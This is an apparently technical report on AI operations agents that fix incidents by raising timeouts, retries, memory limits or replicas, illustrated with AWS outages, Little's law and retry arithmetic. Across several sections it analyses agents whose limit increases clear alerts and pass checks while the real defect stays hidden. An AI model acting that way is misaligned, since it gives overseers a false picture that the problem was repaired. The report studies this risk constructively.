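# Raising timeouts, retries, memory limits and replica counts as an automated fix

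## The four settings, and why automated agents raise them

Shops, banks, maps and most other things people use online run as services, which are programs that stay on and answer requests from users or from one another. Services fail often, and on-call engineers, many of them site reliability engineers (SREs), fix them. Companies now give part of that work to operations agents, which are AI systems that investigate alerts on running software and propose or make changes to it.

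An agent can respond to a failure in many ways. It can undo the last release, restart a program or send the traffic somewhere else. It can also raise one of four numbers in a service's configuration:

- the timeout, the longest time a caller waits for an answer before it gives up;
- the retry count, the number of times a caller repeats a request that failed or timed out;
- the memory limit, the most memory a program may use before the platform kills it;
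- the replica count, the number of identical running copies of a service that share its traffic.

In this report, a "limit increase" means raising any of these settings to stop a failure. It is the right fix when the old value was too low, but when something else broke, it stops the errors without fixing the defect.

### One request through three programs

The documentation for Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, an operations agent for its Azure cloud, works through an example incident. Requests for orders start to fail with "500" errors, the standard web code for a server fault. The agent first considers a recent release as the cause, but drops that explanation because the last release went out three days ago and the errors began half an hour ago. It then finds that the database is at 98% of capacity and that one query takes 8.2 seconds. The orders table has no index on the customer column, so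 the database reads all 2.1 million rows to answer the query. The agent recommends adding the index.

Suppose that the agent, or a tired engineer, had raised the four settings instead. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a front end (the program that builds the page) calls an orders service, which queries the database. The orders service waits at most 5 seconds for the database. Each replica of the service receives 20 requests a second, and each waiting request uses 2 MB of memory. A replica can hold 256 MB of waiting requests before it reaches its memory limit.

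The timeout is the first of the four settings to take effect. The query takes 8.2 seconds, but the orders service stops waiting after 5, so the customer gets a 500 error. Raising the timeout to 10 seconds lets the query finish and removes the error. The customer now waits more than 8 seconds for a page, and error counts don't measure this delay.

Choosing a good timeout requires some knowledge of latency, the time a service takes to answer a request. Average latency is a poor guide. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's SRE handbook, gives the example of a service with an average latency of 100 milliseconds in which 1% of requests take 5 seconds. Those slow requests account for half of the average, and the other requests average about 50 milliseconds. Engineers therefore use percentiles such as the 99th, or p99, which is the time within which 99 of every 100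 requests finish.

According to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon's teams first decide what share of requests they can accept cutting off by mistake, say 0.1%. They then set the timeout at the matching percentile of the downstream service's latency (the downstream service is the one the caller depends on), in this case p99.9. This rule only works with latencies from a healthy period. An agent that applied it to the last half hour of the incident above would get a seemingly well-founded timeout of 8 seconds or more.

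The retry count is set one step up, in the front end. Many failures are brief or affect only some requests, and in those cases a second attempt usually works. If each attempt fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three attempts fail only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the error rate that customers see falls a hundredfold. With the missing index, the failures are not independent, because it slows every attempt. Each attempt also starts another read of 2.1 million rows on a database with almost no capacity left. The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own odds.

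The memory limit is a setting in the platform that runs the service. At many companies this is Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs in containers across a pool of machines. Each container has its own allowance of processor time and memory. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, if a container goes over its memory limit, the operating system may kill a process in it, and Kubernetes then normally restarts the container.

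In the example, the number of requests waiting in a replica equals the arrival rate times the time each one waits. With the 5-second timeout, that was 20 × 5 = 100 requests, or 200 MB. With the 10-second timeout, it is 20 × 8.2 = 164 requests, or 328 MB, which exceeds the memory limit. The longer timeout therefore causes a new failure, in which the replica is killed for running out of memory and all the requests waiting in it fail. Raising the memory limit to 512 MB makes this error disappear as well.

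Adding replicas would have had the same effect as adding memory. With twice as many replicas, each gets 10 requests a second and has 82 waiting, which use 164 MB and fit under the old limit. Many services have an autoscaler, a program that changes the number or size of replicas according to a measured signal, so this can happen without anyone deciding to do it. The company then pays for twice as many replicas, and the database still gets at least as many slow queries as before.

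### Why an agent reaches for the number

Engineers distinguish a mitigation, which is any action that stops the harm to users, from a fix that removes the root cause. A root cause is a defect or condition that must change for the failure not to return, and one incident can have several. In the example, the missing index is the root cause. Each limit increase is at best a mitigation, and the longer timeout is a doubtful one.

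A limit increase is still an attractive mitigation because the change is small and usually takes effect within minutes. In Kubernetes's sample configuration, the memory limit is a single line, `memory: "128Mi"`, and doubling it means editing three characters. A change to the program itself has to go through review, tests and a release, and many agents may not be allowed to write one, though they may still be allowed to change the settings. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that in a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals, writing new code came last among the jobs that people give to agents, and about a quarter of respondents never delegate it.

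A limit increase also needs very little diagnosis. A longer timeout stops timeout errors whether the database lacks an index or the network is dropping packets. The documentation for Lightrun's AI SRE gives the example of a checkout service that has run out of database connections. The example response is to enlarge the connection pool, a setting similar to the four discussed here, and restart the service. The documentation distinguishes such quick, temporary actions from root-cause work.

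A typical alert fires when, say, more than 1% of requests have failed over five minutes. It deliberately measures a symptom. Google advises its engineers to spend much more effort on catching symptoms than causes, because an alert on a symptom wakes somebody only when users are suffering. This is sound advice when a human responds to the alert and investigates why the requests failed, but such an alert is a weaker test of whether a repair worked.

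Some agents treat a cleared alert as the test of whether a fix worked. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe AI Operator, an agent Google built to respond first to its production alerts. AI Operator investigates, looks for the root cause, selects a mitigation and then waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared by then, it stops. If the incident is still going on, it investigates again. A limit increase that keeps the alert quiet through the waiting period therefore passes, even if the defect remains.

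Better alerts narrow this gap. An alert on p99 latency would have caught the 8-second pages, and so would a stricter definition of an error: a team that has promised responses within one second can count every slower response as a failure. Failures that retries mask are harder to see from outside, so engineers need measurements from inside the system to find them. Memory leaks are harder still to detect, because a leaking program keeps allocating memory without releasing it. After a limit increase, it runs normally until it fills the new allowance, which can take far longer than any waiting period. This is a problem for fixes such as Datadog's automatic memory-limit increase.

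Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google use the alert, but they also grade the agent afterwards. An AI rater judges its reasoning, and they check whether its chosen mitigation exactly matches an answer that human experts have verified. This should catch some lucky guesses. But the verified answers record what engineers did to stop the harm, so where engineers habitually add capacity, adding capacity counts as correct.

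These are reasons to expect agents to favour limit increases, but measuring how often they do requires benchmark tests on deliberately broken systems.

### Engineers do it first too

An engineer woken by the same alert at 3 a.m. might well raise the same setting, and the profession's own advice supports doing so. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020), written in a collaboration between Google and the publisher O'Reilly, argues that teams should measure themselves by time to mitigate and work out the full cause afterwards, because an outage does the most damage while users can see it and the search for a cause is very hard to shorten. One of the standard emergency measures it lists, "Upsize", is to add replicas when traffic is too high or when resource use is high everywhere for no apparent reason.

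Extra capacity is expensive, though, and scaling a system is rarely as simple as scaling one program. Even emergency measures require some diagnosis, because the engineer has to know roughly what kind of failure this is. For example, moving traffic away from a copy with a faulty new release achieves little if the next copy receives the same release half an hour later.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, another chapter of the SRE handbook, gives the same priorities. In a major outage, engineers should make the system work as well as it can before looking for the root cause, much as a pilot in an emergency flies the plane before looking for the fault. They should save logs and other evidence while they stop the harm, and document the changes they make while testing, including extra resources, so that they can undo them. Then they should find the cause, correct it and write a postmortem,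 an account of what went wrong and how to prevent a repeat.

An Amazon engineer describes an example of this pattern in the Amazon Builders' Library. One system had a timeout of around 20 milliseconds on calls to another service, and a few calls timed out right after each new deployment. The engineer found that the timer included setting up a new secure connection, which alone took longer than 20 milliseconds. The team raised the timeout to allow for that. Later they changed the program to open its connections at startup, before any traffic arrived, and the problem went away. Raising the limit was reasonable there, partly because the engineers already knew the cause and partly because they later returned to fix it.

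When a workaround is automated, engineers may not come back to fix the underlying problem. Google's engineers argued about this risk long before AI agents existed. In Gmail's early days, a bug in the scheduling system kept knocking tasks out of service. The SRE team built a tool that nudged the scheduler to minimize the effect on users, then discussed whether to automate the whole loop, from detecting the problem to nudging the scheduler, until somebody found a proper fix. Some of them worried that the workaround would delay that fix. Google considers this worry credible, and treats an alert with a rote response as a warning sign that a team has left repairs unfinished.

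An operations agent that raises limits closes the same feedback loop for a much wider range of faults. It also gives engineers much less reason to fix a recurring bug, because the agent clears the alert and leaves a note for the morning instead of waking them every night.

### How far agents may act alone in 2026

Most organisations still keep a person at the approval step. In May 2026 Bob Laliberte, an analyst at TheCube Research, asked 330 IT professionals how they use AI in decisions about their networks. The answers, according to TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma*, were:

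| Use of AI in networking decisions | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Alerts only | 1.2% |
| Recommendations only | 10% |
| Recommendations, with automation that a person triggers | 60% |
| Autonomous actions | 28.5% |

In Laliberte's earlier surveys, the share with autonomous actions was usually about 20%. When asked about the biggest barrier, respondents most often named trust, or the time needed to validate the technology and get comfortable with it (59.7%). The survey covered networks, so it is only a rough guide to what companies allow on their web services.

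Plumb (2026), *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports a newer, more relevant survey of 140 respondents, which VentureBeat ran in August 2026. It found that 27% already let some low-risk agents put changes into production without human validation, while 35% ruled this out for the foreseeable future. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed unreviewed changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. VentureBeat drew the two samples separately from readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the size of that drop may be unreliable. Still, two surveys with different questions both found that a little over a quarter already let agents act alone, which seems a reasonable working figure.

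An approval step protects a system only if the approver can tell a good proposal from a bad one. In the Splunk survey, 62% of respondents said they frequently rely on agents to work out why their systems broke, and more than half had no way to measure whether the agents were right, according to Help Net Security.

The products differ in how much they do on their own. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent tests competing explanations of an incident and recommends an action, as in the example of the missing index. Amazon's cloud division made AWS Ops Agent, the successor to its DevOps Agent, generally available in December 2026. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* describes it as reviewing changes before production and helping to resolve problems. Itiel Shwartz, co-founder of the smaller company Komodor, said in TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT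 infrastructure is expanding* that its agent solves about 30% of cases on its own and only informs a human.

Capacity changes are among the first jobs that companies let agents do without approval. TechTarget advises starting with rollbacks, restarts and scaling events. Google's AI Operator acts alone in minor incidents but needs human approval for critical operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list local capacity shortages among the routine problems they want agents to resolve without an engineer. Google's registry of approved tools for its agents already includes one for adding capacity.

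## A timeout that was nearly too short: Amazon DynamoDB, September 2015

On Sunday, September 20, 2015, a large part of Amazon's cloud malfunctioned for about five hours. The trouble started in DynamoDB, a database service that the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents to other businesses and also uses inside many of its own products. Fortune (2015) named Netflix among the customers with problems, and DatacenterDynamics (2015) reported trouble in 24 AWS services, ten of them in full disruption. (A separate DynamoDB outage, the subject of AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), followed ten years later.)

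Engineers and conventional automation handled the 2015 outage, but it is a good case for judging limit increases. AWS had good reason to lengthen a timeout as part of its response, while another timeout in the same outage was much too long.

### Lists that outgrew their time limit

DynamoDB splits each customer's table into partitions and spreads them over many storage servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, every storage server must periodically confirm which partitions it holds. It sends a request to a central metadata service, which assembles the server's list (AWS calls it the "membership") and sends it back. If the list doesn't arrive within a set time, the storage server retries and stops taking customer requests in the meantime.

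In the months before the outage, many customers adopted a new feature, global secondary indexes, which let them look up rows in a table by a different key. Each index has its own partitions, so a large table with several indexes could double or triple its share of the lists. The metadata service took longer and longer to assemble the longest lists, until some took nearly as long as the storage servers' timeout. AWS didn't notice because it wasn't monitoring list size in detail. It had also given the metadata service too little capacity for such heavy requests.

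Until that Sunday the lists still arrived in time, so an alert on errors had nothing to detect. The timeout may well have been a good choice originally. Amazon's usual rule sets a timeout from a high percentile of healthy latency, so the timeout goes out of date if latency changes after it is measured.

Growth of this kind is a common source of failures. *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues, 2026) examines 444 faults from ten open-source systems that stay hidden until something in the system grows past a threshold. In 176 of them the stored data grew, such as the number of tables or files, and in 154 the load grew. Small-scale tests don't reveal these faults, so companies often discover them in production.

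At 2:19 a.m. Pacific time, a brief network fault disrupted some of the storage servers. Normally they would have fetched their lists and carried on, but this time many of them requested their lists at once. The metadata service slowed down, and the longest lists did not arrive within the time limit. The servers that had requested them withdrew from service and tried again. These retries slowed the metadata service further, so healthy storage servers began to fail their routine checks and withdraw too. By 2:37 the error rate was far above anything in the previous three years, and it settled at about 55%.

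The Amazon Builders' Library warns that when a timeout is too low, a small rise in latency can turn into a complete outage as every request times out and every caller retries. In DynamoDB's case, the retries kept the load high after the network fault had passed, a pattern discussed in the next section.

### Adding capacity to a service that could not respond

AWS's engineers tried to add capacity to the metadata service, but it was too overloaded to process the administrative requests this required. After several failed attempts, they decided at 5:06 to pause requests from the storage servers. This reduced the load enough for the administrative requests to succeed, and the engineers added a lot of capacity before resuming traffic. By 7:10 DynamoDB worked well enough for most customers.

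Adding capacity was therefore the right fix, but it became possible only after someone had cut the load. An operations agent that tried to scale up first would have hit the same obstacle, and retrying would not have removed it.

The outage also affected customers who relied on automation. Amazon's EC2 Auto Scaling, which adds and removes rented servers, kept its records in DynamoDB. Auto Scaling returned many errors until 7:10 and then took until 10:52 to work through its backlog. CloudWatch, the AWS service that collects measurements, delivered some of them late or not at all. An agent working for one of these customers would have had incomplete data and an unreliable way to add replicas.

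The recovery also shows that a low overall error rate can still mean serious problems for some customers. Once the main problem was over, between 0.15% and 0.25% of DynamoDB requests still failed, which AWS considered too low to justify a public notice. An agent whose alert fires at a 1% error rate would have closed the incident on Sunday morning. On Monday, customers began to report stuck tables and high error rates. One part of the metadata service was not yet taking its full share of traffic, and the failures fell mostly on a small group of customers.

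### What Amazon changed

AWS announced that it would lengthen the time allowed for fetching a list. That change alone would have helped only until the lists grew further. If the time needed to build a list is proportional to its length, doubling the timeout allows for a list twice as long, and a customer with a large table could reach that length by adding an index or two.

AWS had already increased the metadata service's capacity. It also began monitoring the size of the lists to plan for growth, and it reduced load by having storage servers request their lists less often. In the longer term, it planned to split the metadata service into many copies, each serving only some of the storage servers, so that an overload would affect fewer of them.

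Sometimes a longer timeout is most of the fix. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon SimpleDB Service Disruption* describes a two-hour outage of SimpleDB, another Amazon database. Several storage nodes lost power at once, and the service that tracks the nodes became busy removing them from its records. This slowed the periodic check-ins that healthy nodes make with that service. The check-ins exceeded their timeout, and after several attempts the healthy nodes took themselves out of service too. Engineers ended the outage by manually raising the timeout and restarting some of the nodes. AWS concluded that it had set the old timeout too low in order to detect failed nodes quickly, and it made a longer one permanent. It also changed the nodes to wait and try again with a longer timeout instead of withdrawing immediately. A longer timeout would have kept the healthy nodes in service because the extra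 work came from a single event.

The login page of the AWS console, the website where customers manage their cloud, had the opposite problem during the DynamoDB outage, because one of its timeouts was too long. Between 5:45 and 7:10, each login stalled for tens of seconds while the login code waited on a call that depended on DynamoDB. The login didn't need the answer, and AWS wrote that the call "should have simply failed quickly" and let the customer in. AWS was already testing a shorter timeout but had not yet put it into production.

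These cases suggest that the right timeout depends on what the caller can do without the answer. A storage server can't safely serve customers without a current list, so it loses little by waiting somewhat longer, while a login page that works without the answer gains nothing from waiting. An error such as "request timed out" looks the same in both cases, so an agent has to read the calling program or know the service to tell them apart.

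### How a longer timeout hides a slowdown

Waiting longer also has a cost that Little's law makes easy to calculate. The law relates the average number of requests in progress, L, to the average rate at which they arrive, λ, and the average time each one takes, W:

L = λ × W

The calculation of waiting requests in the previous section was an instance of Little's law. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof for a system that is empty at the start and end of a period of length T. If N requests arrive in that period and spend a total time A in the system, the arrival rate is λ = N/T and the average time per request is W = A/N. The average number in progress is L = A/T, because each request adds one to the count for exactly as long as it stays. Multiplying N/T by A/N gives A/T, so L = λW. The proof does not require steady arrivals or a particular order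 of handling requests, so the law also holds during an incident.

A hypothetical service receives 200 requests a second and makes one downstream call for each. A call normally takes 0.1 seconds, so 200 × 0.1 = 20 calls are in progress at any time. Each call occupies one of the service's 300 threads, which are workers that handle one request at a time.

Now a fault in the downstream service slows 5% of the calls to 3 seconds, so there are 10 slow calls and 190 normal ones each second. With a 1-second timeout, the program cuts off the slow calls, 5% of requests fail and an alert fires. There are 190 × 0.1 + 10 × 1 = 29 calls in progress. Suppose an agent raises the timeout to 5 seconds. The slow calls now finish, the errors stop and the alert clears, but the number of calls in progress rises to 190 × 0.1 + 10 × 3 = 49.

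Later the same fault gets worse, and the downstream service stops answering altogether. With the 1-second timeout, every call holds its thread for a second and then fails, so 200 threads are busy. With the 5-second timeout, demand rises towards 200 × 5 = 1,000 threads. Starting with all 300 threads free, the program runs out after 300 / 200 = 1.5 seconds, or slightly sooner if 49 calls are already in progress.

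| State of the downstream service | 1-second timeout | 5-second timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 20 in progress, no errors | 20 in progress, no errors |
| 5% of calls take 3 seconds | 29 in progress, 5% errors, alert fires | 49 in progress, no errors, no alert |
| No call returns | 200 in progress, all calls fail | demand heads for 1,000, and all 300 threads are busy within 1.5 seconds |

In the last row, all the calls fail under either setting, but the shorter timeout leaves 100 threads free for pages that don't need the downstream service, and the program can show an error or a simpler page after a second. The longer timeout leaves no threads free. By Little's law, the program can then accept only 60 requests a second, because each of its 300 threads stays busy for 5 seconds.

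The 5-second timeout helped customers during the slowdown, since a page after 3 seconds is usually better than an error. It may be the right permanent setting if the slow calls are legitimate, such as large reports that take 3 seconds to compute. But the team no longer gets its warning, and the program has lost most of its protection against a full stop. Other measurements still show the problem. Average latency has risen from 0.1 to 0.245 seconds, the 99th percentile has risen from 0.1 to 3 seconds, and the number of calls in progress has more than doubled.

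By the same arithmetic, a proposed timeout multiplied by the peak arrival rate should not exceed the size of the pool. Here, with a pool of 300 and a peak rate of 200 per second, the longest timeout that avoids exhausting the pool during a complete hang is 300 / 200 = 1.5 seconds.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, another chapter of its SRE handbook, works through a similar example at a larger scale. A front end has 1,000 threads and receives 1,000 requests a second, which normally take 100 milliseconds each and keep 100 threads busy. Then 5% of the requests stop completing. With a timeout of 100 seconds, those requests need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads, and the remaining 95% need 95. The front end has only 1,000 of the 5,095 threads it needs, so a fault in 5% of requests causes about 80% of all requests to fail. With a 1-second timeout, it would need only 145 threads, and the other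 95% of requests would succeed. Any timeout up to about 18 seconds would keep the front end within its capacity.

Google advises against timeouts that are several orders of magnitude longer than the average request. If a program can tell that a downstream service is unavailable, it should return an error immediately instead of waiting for the timeout.

### Deadlines along a chain of calls

Most requests pass through several services, each with its own timeout, and changing one timeout can make it inconsistent with the others. In the orders example from the previous section, suppose the front end waits at most 6 seconds for the orders service, which waits at most 5 seconds for the database. An agent raises the 5-second timeout to 10 seconds so that the 8.2-second query can finish. The front end still gives up after 6 seconds, so the customer still gets an error, and the database now works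 for 8.2 seconds on an answer that nobody will receive. Under the old setting, the orders service could have abandoned the query after 5 seconds and used the last second to return a useful error.

The standard remedy is deadline propagation. The program at the top of the chain sets one deadline for the whole request, and every later call uses the same one. Unlike a timeout, which is a duration, a deadline is a point in time. If a server has 30 seconds left and spends 7 before calling a second server, the second has 23. If the second spends 4 seconds before calling a third, the third has 19.

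Google also gives an example of what happens without deadline propagation. Server A gives server B 10 seconds to respond. B is busy and takes 8 seconds to start, then calls server C with a fixed timeout of 20 seconds. C takes the request off its queue 5 seconds later, when 13 seconds have passed and A has already given up. C does the work anyway because its timeout has 15 seconds left. If B had passed on the 2 seconds remaining from A's deadline, C would have dropped the request immediately.

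gRPC, a widely used open-source framework for calls between services, supports this, but developers have to know its defaults. According to gRPC's *Deadlines*, a call has no deadline unless the developer sets one, so a client can wait practically forever. Passing the deadline on to further calls is automatic in Java and Go, while C++ developers have to switch it on. Because the clocks of two servers may disagree, gRPC sends the time remaining instead of the deadline itself. If a user server receives a request with 2 seconds left and spends half a second on it, it gives the billing server 1.5 seconds. A newer protocol, Bebop RPC, sends the absolute time instead, as *Simplicity Scales* (2026) describes, which avoids the subtraction at each step but depends on the servers' clocks agreeing.

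Deadline propagation limits the effect of raising a timeout. If the front end allows 6 seconds, the database call will end when those 6 seconds are up, even if an agent raises the orders service's timeout to 10 or 100 seconds. To give the query more time, the agent would have to raise the front end's deadline, where the effect on customers is easier to see.

Servers must also stop working on a request when its deadline passes. gRPC cancels the call, but the developer has to write the code that stops any work the call started. Even quick cancellation comes too late for some of the work. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) overloaded vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models, with callers that gave up after 120 seconds and tried again. With cancellation on, 79–85% of vLLM's prompt processing for one of the models tested went to requests it later cancelled. Roughly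 a quarter to a half of that work was already on the graphics processor when the cancellation arrived, and vLLM could not stop it.

### A tool that sets timeouts automatically

Researchers tried to automate the choice of a timeout well before language models could do it. *TFix* (He, Dai and Gu, 2019) repairs badly chosen timeouts in server software written in Java, and *TFix+* (He, Dai and Gu, 2021) extends this to programs that lack a timeout where they need one. Both use program analysis and measurements of the running system.

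The researchers cite the DynamoDB outage as motivation, but their accounts of its cause differ. In their 2019 slides, they attributed it to the lack of a proper limit on retries. In 2021, they attributed it to an improper timeout under an unexpected increase in workload. AWS's remedies suggest that both mattered, along with capacity and monitoring.

TFix+ starts when a separate detector traces a slowdown or a hang to a timeout problem. For a program that already has a timeout, it then works in four steps:

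1. It compares how long and how often each function runs with normal operation. A function that runs far longer than usual suggests a timeout that is too long. One that runs far more often, and lasts about as long as the timeout each time, suggests a timeout that is too short, because the program keeps trying and keeps cutting itself off.
2. It follows the data through the program's code to find the setting that controls this function's timeout.
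3. It predicts how long the function should take. It does this with a formula fitted to earlier healthy runs, which relates running time to conditions such as file size and network traffic. It then adds a safety margin based on the formula's errors on those runs.
4. It applies the new value, repeats the workload that caused the failure, and runs the tests that come with the software.

The 2019 version used a cruder method for timeouts that were too short. It multiplied the old value by a fixed ratio, repeatedly if necessary.

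TFix+ fixed 15 of the 16 real bugs that He and colleagues reproduced from six open-source systems, diagnosing each in under ten seconds. Only four of the 16 cases were limit increases. In seven the tool shortened the timeout, once from two hours to 0.11 seconds, and in five it dealt with a missing one. The researchers also assessed 91 known timeout bugs by hand and concluded that TFix+ would fix 72 completely and 12 partly. The other seven had values written directly into the code, where the tool can't find a setting to change.

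In the experiments, TFix+ failed on only one case, a program that hung while reading data. TFix+ added a timeout that ended the hang, but a full repair also had to save the data held in memory, which would otherwise be lost. The software's own tests detected that the repair was incomplete.

One of the four limit increases worked around a bug in the file system HDFS without repairing it. A main server regularly sends a copy of its index of files to a backup server, with a timeout of 60 seconds. When the copy became too large or the network too slow, the transfer timed out and restarted endlessly. TFix+ raised the timeout to 138.68 seconds, which was enough in the researchers' test, where the transfer took 119.64 seconds. HDFS's developers kept the 60-second timeout but changed the program to send the file in pieces, with the timeout applying to each piece. Their version can handle a much larger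 file and still detects a dead connection within a minute.

The tool's validation would not detect this difference. It checks that the same workload no longer fails and that the existing tests still pass, but not how many requests pile up if the other side hangs or whether a caller further up has a shorter deadline. Some of the new timeouts are also barely long enough. For one bug, TFix+ raised a timeout from 10 to 13.10 seconds for an operation that took 13.05, so a run that was 1% slower would have failed again until the tool recalculated.

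The method should handle a sudden defect, such as the missing index, better than gradual growth. If the table hasn't grown, a formula fitted to healthy runs still predicts a fast query, so the proposed timeout stays short and the repeated workload fails. The tool then correctly finds no valid fix. The 2019 method would have doubled the timeout from 5 seconds to 10, and that change would have passed its test.

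When the workload grows gradually, the prediction rises with it. He and colleagues intend this, because a fixed timeout can't adapt to changes in load. Such a formula would have given DynamoDB's storage servers more time as their lists grew, which might well have kept them in service on September 20. It would also have let the lists keep growing unmonitored, on a metadata service that already had too little capacity for them.

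## Retries that keep an outage going: the experiments and Amazon EC2, October 2025

Most outages end soon after their cause does, but in the DynamoDB outage of 2015, retries kept the metadata service overloaded for hours after a brief network fault. Researchers call this a metastable failure, one that sustains itself after its trigger has gone.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) draws on years of experience with large systems to give a general account of such failures. The system starts in a vulnerable state, in which it handles its normal load but couldn't recover by itself from some temporary overloads. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty release, then overloads it. A sustaining loop keeps it overloaded, because the overload creates extra work that prolongs it.

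*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the vulnerable state with a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which is a fast store of recent answers, can handle 90% of requests, so the site can serve 3,000 a second while sending only 300 to the database. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives all 3,000, ten times what it can handle. Its answers then arrive too late for the program to store them in the cache, so the cache stays empty.

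Retries can keep the same database overloaded even without a cache. Suppose it receives 280 requests a second and callers retry each failed request once. If a stall of a few seconds makes every request time out, demand doubles to 560 requests a second, which is more than the database can handle, so requests keep timing out after the stall ends. To be sure of recovering, the operators would have to cut traffic below 150 requests a second, even though the database handled 280 without trouble before the stall.

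Bronson and colleagues regard the loop rather than the trigger as the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. The Amazon engineer Brooker (2021) found this uncontroversial and thought their list of triggers was far from complete. For an operations agent, this means that undoing a bad release may not end the outage it started.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose that each attempt at a request fails with probability p and that the caller makes up to r retries. The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, which has probability p, the third only if the first two fail, which has probability p², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

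1 + p + p² + … + p^r = (1 − p^(r+1)) / (1 − p)

When every attempt fails, p is 1, each term in the sum is 1, and the total is r + 1.

The example is a service that can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600, from callers that retry up to three times. The table's last column adds a retry budget, which caps retries at a share of ordinary requests. A budget of 10% of 600 requests allows 60 retries a second.

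| Attempts that fail | Attempts per request | Demand per second, three retries | Demand per second, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 606 | 606 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 667 | 660 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 1,125 | 660 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 2,063 | 660 |
| 100% | 4 | 2,400 | 660 |

At low failure rates the retries add almost no load, so a high retry count looks harmless on an ordinary day. Demand exceeds the capacity of 1,000 at a failure rate somewhere between 10% and 50%.

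Suppose the service stalls completely for 10 seconds and callers time out after 2 seconds. Without retries, 6,000 requests are waiting when the service resumes. It can process 400 more requests a second than arrive, so it clears the queue in 15 seconds. Errors stop after about 10 seconds, when the queue is down to 2,000 requests, which the service can process within the 2-second timeout.

With three retries, the callers send 600 attempts a second, then 1,200, 1,800 and 2,400, as each round of timeouts adds more retries. By the end of the stall, 16,800 attempts are waiting. A new request waits about 17 seconds, but its caller times out after 2. Every attempt therefore fails, the callers keep sending 2,400 a second, and the queue grows by 1,400 a second even though the service is running at full speed. With the 10% budget, 6,480 attempts are waiting at the end of the stall, and errors stop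 after about 13 seconds.

This calculation assumes that new requests arrive at a steady 600 a second, callers retry as soon as they time out, and a retry takes as much work as a first attempt. It also assumes that the service handles requests in order of arrival and can queue an unlimited number of them. The most important assumption is that the service still processes requests whose callers have timed out. If it could discard those requests without using any capacity, as deadline propagation is meant to allow, it would skip most of the queue and recover.

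Raising the retry count from three to five would increase demand on the stuck service to 3,600 attempts a second. Adding replicas would end the failure only if they brought capacity to more than 2.4 times its current level, even though the service could normally carry this load with 40% to spare. More memory would only let the service hold a longer queue. A longer timeout could end the failure if it came early enough. If callers began to wait 30 seconds at the moment the stall ended, new requests would succeed after about 17 seconds and the retries would stop. By Little's law, the callers would also need room for about 10,000 requests in progress (600 a second × 17 seconds). If the change came a minute later, the queue would already hold about 100,000 attempts, and 30 seconds would be far too short.

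Huang and colleagues derive a load below which no trigger can leave a system stuck. It equals the normal capacity divided by the largest possible amplification, which for retries alone is r + 1, where r is the maximum number of retries per request. With no cap on retries, no load is safe. With a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, the safe load is 333 with two retries and 167 with five, so a service that receives 300 is safe with two retries and vulnerable with five. An agent that raises the limit from two to five to clear a few errors will see the errors disappear and no other effect until the next trigger, possibly months later.

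Retries at several layers multiply. In an example from the Amazon Builders' Library, a customer's call passes through five layers before it reaches a database, and each layer makes up to three attempts. If the database fails every query, one call can become 3⁵ = 243 queries. That maximum is reached only if the upper layers wait while the lower ones finish all their attempts. A fourth attempt at one layer would raise it to 324, and a fourth at every layer to 1,024. For operations that use few resources, Amazon usually retries at a single point in the chain. An agent that sees only one service's configuration can't easily check whether retries are limited in this way.

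### Metastable failures in public incident reports

To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues read incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies, over 600 according to a talk by Huang (2022). They looked for a temporary trigger, work that multiplied, and typical remedies such as dropping traffic. They found 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter. The failures commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable.

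Retries were the most common sustaining effect, present in at least 11 of the 21 public cases. Engineers dropped or throttled load in more than half of the cases. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement, and they marked some cases as only plausible. The study is good evidence that retries often prolong large outages. Because companies publish reports mainly about severe outages, it doesn't show what share of ordinary incidents retries prolong.

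In one case, a database cluster running at 10–30% of its capacity recovered by itself as soon as a large trigger ended, despite heavy retries, which fits the idea of a safe load.

Huang and colleagues argue that AWS and Spotify each made later failures more likely when they responded to earlier ones. After SimpleDB's 2014 outage, AWS made its storage servers keep retrying instead of withdrawing. The researchers object that unlimited retries strengthen the feedback loop that keeps an outage going, and they point to a similar failure in DynamoDB about a year later. DynamoDB is a separate database, so its outage is evidence that such a design is dangerous, but doesn't show that the SimpleDB repair caused the failure. The repair also included a longer timeout, which reduces how often servers retry. Spotify's engineers added detailed logging of failed requests after one outage to understand it,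 and in the next outage the logging made every retry use more resources.

### Making a database fail on purpose

Huang and colleagues also reproduced a retry storm, an overload in which retries make up much of the load and cause more failures. They ran the MongoDB database on three servers. A client sent it about 6,200 requests a second, waited up to 3 seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. After one minute, they took away most of the main server's processor time for about 10 seconds, then restored it.

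| Processor time removed | Duration | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
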